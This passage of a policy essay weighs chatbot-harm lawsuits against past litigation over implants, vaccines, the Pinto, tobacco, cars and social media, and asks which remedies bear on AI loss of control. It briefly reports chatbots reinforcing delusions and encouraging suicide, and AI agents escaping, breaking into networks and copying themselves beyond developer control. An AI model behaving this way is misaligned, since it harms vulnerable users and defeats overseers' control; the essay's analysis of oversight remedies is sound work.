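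*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that reports of this kind cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse. That is true of the reports alone, but together with the experiments and the chat logs, they make it likely that agreeable chatbots have worsened delusions in some people who were already ill or becoming ill. It is plausible that chatbots have occasionally set off a psychosis that would not otherwise have happened, but no study shows how often.

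There is less evidence on suicide. Transcripts can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide, but no published study appears to have compared suicide rates among similar people who did and did not use chatbots. A jury in San Francisco will not need such a study to decide whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in one boy's death. The jury could find that it was even if chatbots prevented more suicides overall than they caused.

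### Breast implants

Courts and reporters have dealt with this kind of uncertainty before. In the 1980s some American women with silicone breast implants developed connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Connie Chung interviewed several of them on CBS in December 1990. A year later a San Francisco jury awarded one woman, Mariann Hopkins, $7.3 million against the leading manufacturer, Dow Corning. In 1992 a Houston jury awarded another woman $25 million against a different company.

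The FDA restricted silicone implants in April 1992, mainly to women having breast reconstruction and to clinical trials. The law required manufacturers to show that their implants were safe, and after nearly thirty years of sales they had not done the necessary studies. Internal memos also showed that Dow Corning's staff had worried about leaking gel and inadequate testing. The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, did not claim that implants caused disease.

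In June 1994, Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published the first good comparison, of 749 Minnesota women with breast implants and 1,498 similar women without them. Five women with implants and ten without developed a connective-tissue disease, which is the same rate. The study was too small to rule out a near tripling of the risk. Dow Corning, facing thousands of lawsuits, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed the larger studies that had followed and found no convincing evidence that implants caused these diseases. The FDA let silicone implants back on the general market in 2006.

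Marcia Angell, an editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained in *Science on Trial* (1996) how so many women could sincerely but mistakenly blame silicone breast implants for their illnesses. About 1% of American women had implants and about 1% had a connective-tissue disease, so around 10,000 women would have had both by coincidence. Lawyers could therefore find many sick plaintiffs even if silicone had made none of them ill.

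The manufacturers still deserved some blame, because their implants were dangerous in ways that the famous trials had mostly overlooked. The Institute of Medicine found that ruptures, painful hardening and repeat operations were common. Regulators later linked some textured implants to a rare lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system) that had played almost no part in the lawsuits.

### The whooping-cough vaccine

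In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary about parents who believed the whooping-cough vaccine had damaged their children's brains. Doctors gave the vaccine in the first year of life, when severe childhood epilepsies often first appear, so some children would by chance have fallen ill within days of an injection. Lawsuits against the manufacturers rose from a handful a year in the late 1970s to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

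By the end of 1984, only one company was still distributing the whooping cough vaccine in the United States, and health officials told doctors to postpone booster doses so that there would be enough for infants. The price of a dose rose from less than 20 cents to more than $11 by 1986, mostly to cover the cost of lawsuits. In Britain, where a similar scare had begun in 1974, the share of children vaccinated fell from about 80% to about 30%, and large epidemics of whooping cough followed.

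Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. It set up a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate families without requiring them to prove that a manufacturer was at fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Families could get help and manufacturers could stay in business without first settling whether vaccines caused the injuries. In 1995 officials narrowed the presumption for brain damage as the evidence against a link grew.

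In 2006, twenty years after the law, Samuel Berkovic and colleagues found a likely explanation for some of the cases. They tested 14 people whose brain damage doctors had attributed to the vaccine, and 11 had mutations in a gene associated with severe epilepsy. The vaccine often caused fever, and fever can bring on a first seizure in a child with such a mutation. The parents were probably right that the injection came before the seizure and may have triggered it, but probably wrong that their child would otherwise have stayed healthy.

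Many of the Vanderbilt patients may be in a similar position, since most were having a first episode and the chatbot seemed to have worsened symptoms they already had. But while children with this epilepsy seem to fare much the same whether or not a vaccination brings on the first seizure, a worsened delusion can have serious consequences, as it did for Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. A chatbot can do serious harm without having caused the illness if it delays treatment or makes someone more certain of an imaginary enemy.

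### The Ford Pinto memo

Burns from a car fire are easier to trace to their cause, but the best-known American story about a dangerous car was also misleading. In "Pinto Madness", a 1977 article in *Mother Jones* magazine, Mark Dowie wrote that the fuel tank in Ford's small Pinto tended to burst when the car was hit from behind. He estimated that at least 500 people had burned to death, and perhaps as many as 900.

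Dowie's most damaging evidence was a Ford memo that valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. Ford estimated that preventing them would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. Readers took the memo to mean that Ford had decided to let Pinto drivers burn to save $11 a car.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected most of this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford prepared the memo for federal regulators who were considering a new safety standard, years after the Pinto went on sale. It dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered American cars and light trucks in general. The $200,000 figure came from the regulators. The judge in the most famous Pinto trial kept the memo out of evidence, so it can't explain why the jury awarded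 $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to $3.5 million.

The number of deaths was also far lower. Federal investigators knew of 27 deaths in Pintos that had caught fire after rear-end collisions, among more than two million sold. Schwartz found that Pintos made up 1.9% of the cars on the road in the mid-1970s and a similar share of those in fatal crashes involving fire. Pintos did do worse in fires after rear-end collisions, but such fires were rare. The victims had a real complaint, because Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank could leak and the company had passed up inexpensive improvements. But the Pinto was a fairly ordinary small car with one weakness, not the uniquely deadly car the press had described.

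### Where the chatbot stories could mislead

In the implant and vaccine cases, the illness was common among people who had never used the product, and for years nobody had compared users with similar non-users. In the Pinto case, one damning document seemed to make further evidence unnecessary. The chatbot cases have all of these features.

Psychosis and suicide are common, and there are almost no good comparisons. The Raines' lawyers also have OpenAI's 2024 rules on conversations about self-harm, which could shock a jury. Like the Pinto memo, those rules could look different once people know who wrote them and why.

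OpenAI's estimates of distress could cause the same trouble. A lawyer could tell a jury that the company knew of 1.2 million suicidal users a week and kept selling the product. That would be roughly accurate but misleading, because the company has the figure only because it looked. Juries that punish companies for such estimates will encourage them to stop making them, much as manufacturers learned from the Pinto case to be careful about what they put in writing.

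Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* overstated a similar figure when it reported that one in 1,300 of almost 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude "led to reality distortion". The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, had rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, but had not followed the users to find out whether any distortion occurred.

The stories could also understate the harm. A man who spends his savings on an imaginary discovery may never sue or see a psychiatrist, in which case neither the courts nor the two studies of medical records would have counted him. Milder effects could reach far more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other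 people. The link could instead arise because lonely people keep using chatbots for longer, and nearly two-thirds of the sample dropped out. If the effect is real, though, it is too ordinary to make the news.

Epidemiologists linked cigarettes to lung cancer fairly quickly because heavy smokers got the disease many times as often as non-smokers. If chatbots had an effect that large in these cases, it would probably be visible already, though a small effect would not be.

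Chatbots also leave better evidence than implants did. Nobody could see whether silicone was affecting a woman's immune system, but a transcript records what the chatbot wrote and how the user answered, sometimes over months. Transcripts make individual cases easier to judge, though they don't show how many there are.

Lawsuits can also mislead because they are decided too late or too early. Many of the AI lawsuits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Juries may still be hearing about it in 2027 or later, when it has little in common with the product people use. The implant companies lost in court before the best evidence existed.

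OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty more than any outside researcher. When it first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, it later restored the model only for paying customers. With users' consent and privacy safeguards, researchers could link chat histories to medical records and check whether heavy users who lost the model then had fewer psychiatric emergencies than similar users who got it back. The groups would differ in other ways, since people who pay for a chatbot may be more attached to it. Comparing each group with its own record from before August would remove much of that problem.

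## Whether remedies for one harm reach others

Max Tegmark's plan to start with child safety assumes that helping the people chatbots have injured would also protect others. Even an exact count of the injured would not show whether this is true, but the campaigns over cigarettes, cars and social media offer a test. Each began with one group of victims, so we can check whether it later protected other people.

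### Cigarettes

Smokers and their families started suing American cigarette companies in 1954. Over the next forty years they filed about 800 claims and won only two at trial, and appeal courts overturned both verdicts. The companies' most successful defence was that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. From 1966 a federal law required a health warning on every packet, which strengthened that defence.

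In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but found her 80% responsible for her own illness. The family never collected the money. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in the same case that federal law on warning labels, which were meant to protect smokers, shielded cigarette companies from many claims that they should have warned smokers better. A label on ChatGPT about emotional dependence might help some users, but OpenAI's lawyers would probably cite it in the company's defense in the next lawsuit.

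In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies could not blame the plaintiff for choosing to smoke, because the plaintiff was the state. That same month, newspapers began reporting on thousands of pages that a paralegal had secretly copied from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 document, the company's top lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive. Only weeks before the newspaper reports, seven tobacco executives had told Congress under oath that they did not believe it was.

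Those papers were leaked, but Minnesota's lawsuit, which reached trial in 1998, forced the companies to hand over far more in discovery, over 30 million pages. The argument was now much less about what smokers had chosen and more about what the companies had known and hidden.

While the tobacco suits were still under way, the political scientist Lynn Mather argued in *Theorizing About Trial Courts* (1998) that the litigation had helped to put tobacco on the political agenda, redefined the problem and the possible policies, and given opponents of smoking new legal and political resources. She distinguished causal arguments about the power of courts from constitutive ones. Roughly, a suit has a causal effect if a company changes its conduct because of a ruling, and a constitutive effect if people come to understand the problem differently and so demand different things. She published the article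 before it was known whether federal regulation would follow.

Another decade passed before the largest companies settled with 46 states in November 1998. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and to put their internal documents online. The FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency the power. Congress granted that power only in 2009, eleven years after the settlement and 55 years after the first suit.

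The tobacco documents had the widest reach beyond the original lawsuits. The Justice Department used them in a separate case, in which a federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades. The method of suing also spread. The Manhattan Institute's *Trial Lawyers, Inc*, a hostile account by a free-market think tank, describes how private lawyers learned from the tobacco cases that there was "no better plaintiff" than a state government, then used the same approach in suits over guns, opioids and climate change.

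The 2009 law also let the FDA extend its authority to other tobacco products. In 2016 the agency extended it to e-cigarettes, which hardly existed when the states sued. The protection came late, when about three million American schoolchildren were already using e-cigarettes, but it didn't require a new act of Congress.

Other people benefited less. People exposed to secondhand smoke got most of their protection from separate state and local smoking bans. States spent only a small part of the settlement money on preventing smoking. The companies' payments also rose and fell with cigarette sales, which gave states a financial interest in continued sales.

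### Cars

In the early 1960s, carmakers and many safety officials blamed crashes mainly on drivers, and their usual remedies were better driving lessons and stricter policing. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, blamed the design of cars in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. In its most famous chapter, he wrote that the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car, could make drivers lose control in a turn. GM was facing more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair.

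Nader also described a danger in every car, the "second collision", in which the people inside hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Carmakers could make this collision less deadly whoever had caused the crash, so the driver's fault no longer mattered much.

In March 1966 GM's president apologised to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The Senate passed a car safety bill in June by 76 votes to 0. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September, less than ten months after Nader's book appeared and without anyone needing to win a big verdict first.

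Congress created what became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with power to set safety standards for all new vehicles, and made manufacturers tell owners about defects, when it could have just ordered GM to fix the Corvair. The broader approach turned out to be wise, because in 1972 NHTSA concluded that the early Corvair, the law's most famous example, handled no worse than similar cars of its time. A law about only the Corvair's suspension would have fixed a doubtful problem, whereas the general law was still useful.

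NHTSA has since dealt with many dangers that Congress did not discuss in 1966. It pressed Ford to recall the Pinto, and in 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency investigated their driver-assistance software. NHTSA could do this because Congress had made it responsible for any unreasonable risk from motor vehicles. The FDA could regulate e-cigarettes for a similar reason.

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a case about the Corvair's steering column, a federal appeals court ruled that carmakers must design for crashes because crashes are foreseeable, even though they are not a car's intended use. Most American courts came to accept the rule. It weakens a company's defence that users broke its terms of use, since misuse can be foreseeable too.

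But the 1966 law did not cover every danger from cars, or even the largest ones. Exhaust harmed people who never got into a car, and Congress dealt with it mainly through the Clean Air Act of 1970 and a different agency. The 1966 law also did not require carmakers to get new models approved for crash safety. Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA tests some of them after they go on sale.

Having an agency didn't guarantee vigorous regulation either. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the law professors Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described how NHTSA, after defeats in court, shifted from writing new standards towards recalls. A recall fixes a fault in a particular model, which is close to the piecemeal approach Congress had rejected.

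### Social media

The suits against social media companies are the direct model for the chatbot cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center was suing platforms before it helped Megan Garcia sue Character Technologies, and Google has been a defendant in both kinds of case. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Several courts have decided that it does not protect a company's own design choices, so the lawyers blame an app's design.

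Two juries accepted versions of this argument in March 2026, a day apart. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube "negligent in the design or operation of their platforms" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child, won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Good Morning America's *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* (2026) reports that Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and that the jury also faulted the companies for failing to warn users.

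The damages are small for Meta and Google, but thousands of similar suits are pending. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. The companies appealed in July, so it could still be reversed. Because the jury found negligence, its verdict does not settle whether an app is a product under strict liability, a point OpenAI disputes in San Francisco.

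The New Mexico case shows more about remedies, because a judge had to decide what Meta must change. The state's attorney general had accused the company of misleading the public and exposing children to sexual exploitation. The jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or $375 million. After a second trial, held without a jury, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment.

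Biedscheid relied heavily on Meta's internal documents. In a 2019 test, for instance, staff found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. He also rejected the defense that New Mexico's teenagers had many other troubles. He reasoned that a defendant is responsible for the harm it adds, even if a less vulnerable person would have suffered less. If judges in the chatbot cases agree, OpenAI will gain less by pointing to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

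The judgment also covered AI chatbots. New Mexico's suit, filed in December 2023, was over social media, but by the time of the trials Meta was also offering chatbots on its platforms. Biedscheid wrote that the company had shown "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use them as instructed. He considered such misuse foreseeable, much as the court in *Larsen* had considered crashes. He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised exchanges between its chatbots and under-18s, and to stop adults from acting out such exchanges involving a child.

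So the remedy spread to a new product but still addressed the same harm, the sexual exploitation of children. Biedscheid was much less willing to interfere with the features that keep everyone scrolling. He agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms contribute to compulsive use, but he left them alone.

He thought that changing them could violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because they determine which posts people see. He also worried that strict limits on Meta, the only company before him, could damage it and send teenagers to its rivals. He wrote that rules for the whole industry had to come from legislators or the executive.

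### What Meta agreed to change

The federal trial of claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's office. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, and Texas more than $1 billion under a separate deal. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement.

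The table lists the main changes to Facebook and Instagram, as described by Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*.

| Change | Who it covers |
| --- | --- |
| A combined limit of two hours a day | Teenagers |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | Teenagers |
| No push notifications during school hours, unless a parent allows them | Teenagers |
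| Hidden counts of likes and reactions, unless a parent allows them | Teenagers |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Teenagers |
| The option of a chronological feed that is not personalised | Teenagers |
| Better methods of estimating age | In practice, everyone |

Only the last change affects adults, and its purpose is to identify children. The states obtained a chronological feed only for teenagers, though it might suit plenty of adults. New Mexico's judgment goes a little further, requiring Meta to show adults there a monthly banner with links to safety information and to keep its data open to outside researchers. University boards, not Meta, decide which researchers qualify.

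The settlement does contain one provision that could reach other companies. Meta is withholding about $5.3 billion until Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks, and each pay a similar amount. This gives the states a strong reason to pursue those companies. Meta's own incentives are mixed. Its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to join because teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another", but Meta keeps the $5.3 billion if the other companies refuse.

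James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, called the deal "proof that the prospect of paying real money works" (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, dismissed the payment as "peanuts". Meta's revenue for 2025 was $201 billion (Canadian Lawyer, *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*), so even the full $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, would cost the company less than 1% of that each year. The new limits on teenagers may matter more to Meta, since they reduce the time it can show them advertisements.

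Calvert calls the settlement a ten-year experiment because Meta's obligations expire after ten years. He also reports the criticism that a statute requiring some of the same changes would violate the First Amendment. If that is right, a settlement can sometimes bring about changes that a legislature cannot require, but it binds only the company that signed it.

Social media litigation has given the chatbot cases a legal theory and a coalition of state officials. It has not created a regulator, whereas Congress took less than a year to create a general one for cars in 1966. Nor has it required companies to test products before release, and it has done little for adults. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement leaves thousands of suits by individuals and school districts pending, so further remedies may follow.

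### Which AI remedies would bear on loss of control

The examples of cars and cigarettes suggest that a remedy is most likely to reach a new danger if it covers a whole class of products and someone keeps the power to act. A remedy that names one injury or age group seldom extends to others. The next table applies this to the remedies plaintiffs and legislators have sought from AI companies.

| Remedy | Who has sought it | Bearing on loss of control |
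| --- | --- | --- |
| Age checks and parental controls | The Raines, and the authors of California's Adam's Law | None |
| A firm stop to conversations about self-harm | The Raines | None |
| Accurate safety claims | Eight states | Slight, because a company can comply by promising less |
| Disclosure of internal documents | Plaintiffs, through discovery | Considerable, if the documents become public |
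| Independent audits | The authors of Adam's Law | Depends on what the auditors may examine |
| Power to block unsafe models | Senate negotiators | Direct |
| A halt to further development | Four advocacy groups | Direct, but a court is unlikely to order it |

The most promising by-product of the family suits is the documents they could bring out. To prove that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o, the Raines' lawyers will want records of how the company tests models and who can overrule the testers. The same people and procedures may be involved when a model has dangerous capabilities. California's suit over Hugging Face should bring out records that are even more relevant, such as those showing what staff knew about earlier escapes.

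People outside the case may not see these files. The tobacco companies published theirs because the settlement required it, but none of the Meta terms that Calvert lists requires publication. AI companies would also have a better excuse for secrecy than the tobacco companies had, since a full account of how an agent broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. States could address this concern by asking for the files to go to a regulator or to approved researchers.

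The rule in *Larsen* could also matter for loss of control. It requires carmakers to assume that some drivers will crash, and to limit the damage when they do. By the same reasoning, an AI company would have to assume that some of its agents will misbehave, and to build test environments and monitoring that contain them. But the comparison applies only to models that these measures can contain, and no judge can establish that they will contain future models.

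Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request for a child safety monitor because the standards were too vague, and audits raise the same problem. He compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor can normally check whether known pollutants are below agreed levels, but the state wanted this monitor to choose the pollutants and set the levels as well.

There is no agreed level for the risk of losing control of an AI system either. A judge would probably be more comfortable with duties that an outsider can check, such as monitoring every agent that can run code or reporting each escape within a day. OpenAI has already introduced some monitoring of this kind, so a court could make it compulsory, much as Biedscheid mostly adopted measures that Meta had proposed. Such an order would be no stricter than what the company was willing to do.

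Courts would have even more trouble imposing a halt to development. Biedscheid would not impose an industry-wide change on one defendant, and Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its own commitment to pause. The four groups that sued in San Francisco tried to avoid this problem by naming five companies, but their suit leaves out Chinese developers, over whom a California judge would have little control.

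A further obstacle is that Biedscheid limited the remedies to present harms. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year programme of treatment and prevention, but he cut it to five years because a longer one would deal with harms "beyond those that exist today". He also stressed that the injuries to New Mexico's teenagers were not "doubtful, eventual, or contingent", terms that all apply to a future loss of control. California's suit against OpenAI is also for public nuisance. A New Mexico ruling does not bind California's courts, but a judge there could reason in the same way and order remedies for the Hugging Face attack but not for a much worse harm that has yet to happen.

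Even the penalty formula leads to larger penalties for everyday harms. The New Mexico jury multiplied $5,000 by the number of young people Meta had misled. Under that formula, a chatbot company with millions of teenage users could owe billions, while an agent that breaks into one company's servers might produce very few violations, however alarming the attack.

A general regulator could do more, but it would have to act earlier than NHTSA usually does. NHTSA can order a recall after a few hundred crashes because the cars can still be repaired. Similarly, OpenAI could withdraw a chatbot from its own servers within hours. But nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work), or after it has copied itself to computers its developer does not control.

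### When nobody could pay

In all these cases, the companies could afford to compensate for the injuries. The cigarette makers paid the states out of future sales, and Meta will pay out of future advertising revenue.

Suppose an AI company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $20 trillion. A $10 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected loss by $100 billion (half of 1% of $20 trillion). But it reduces the company's expected liability by only $2.5 billion (half of 1% of $500 billion), so executives who considered only liability would skip it.

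The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. It gets worse as the disaster gets larger, because the company's maximum loss stays the same. If the disaster were extinction, the company would pay nothing in court. Executives would have other reasons to avoid extinction, including their own lives and families, but those reasons do not come from the courts and do not influence anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

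In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for a partial solution, in which courts would award punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been catastrophic. If an incident did $1 million of damage, and incidents like it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $20 trillion disaster, the company would owe an extra $2 billion. It would then pay for the risk before a disaster that could leave it bankrupt or leave no courts to hold it liable. The Hugging Face attack is the kind of incident he had in mind.

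The 1 in 10,000 probability would be hard to establish in court, because experts disagree about such figures by factors of a hundred or more and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. The Supreme Court also suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, which would limit the award in this example to less than $10 million. A legislature could set large civil penalties for near misses, but companies would then have a stronger reason to hide these incidents.

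Compulsory insurance would also help, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster will want to inspect the company before covering it. It works only for losses that insurers can cover, and Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that these might not include a catastrophe.

Lawsuits also need time and repeated cases to work. Lawyers for smokers lost for forty years before the states found a better argument, and throughout that time smoking kept harming new people who could sue. People who fear losing control of AI don't expect to have decades to try different legal arguments, or to get a second case if the first is disastrous enough.

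Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators carry insurance and capped what they would owe after an accident, because private insurers could not cover the worst case. Operators also needed a federal licence before they could start a reactor, so Congress was not relying on the threat of lawsuits alone to keep reactors safe.
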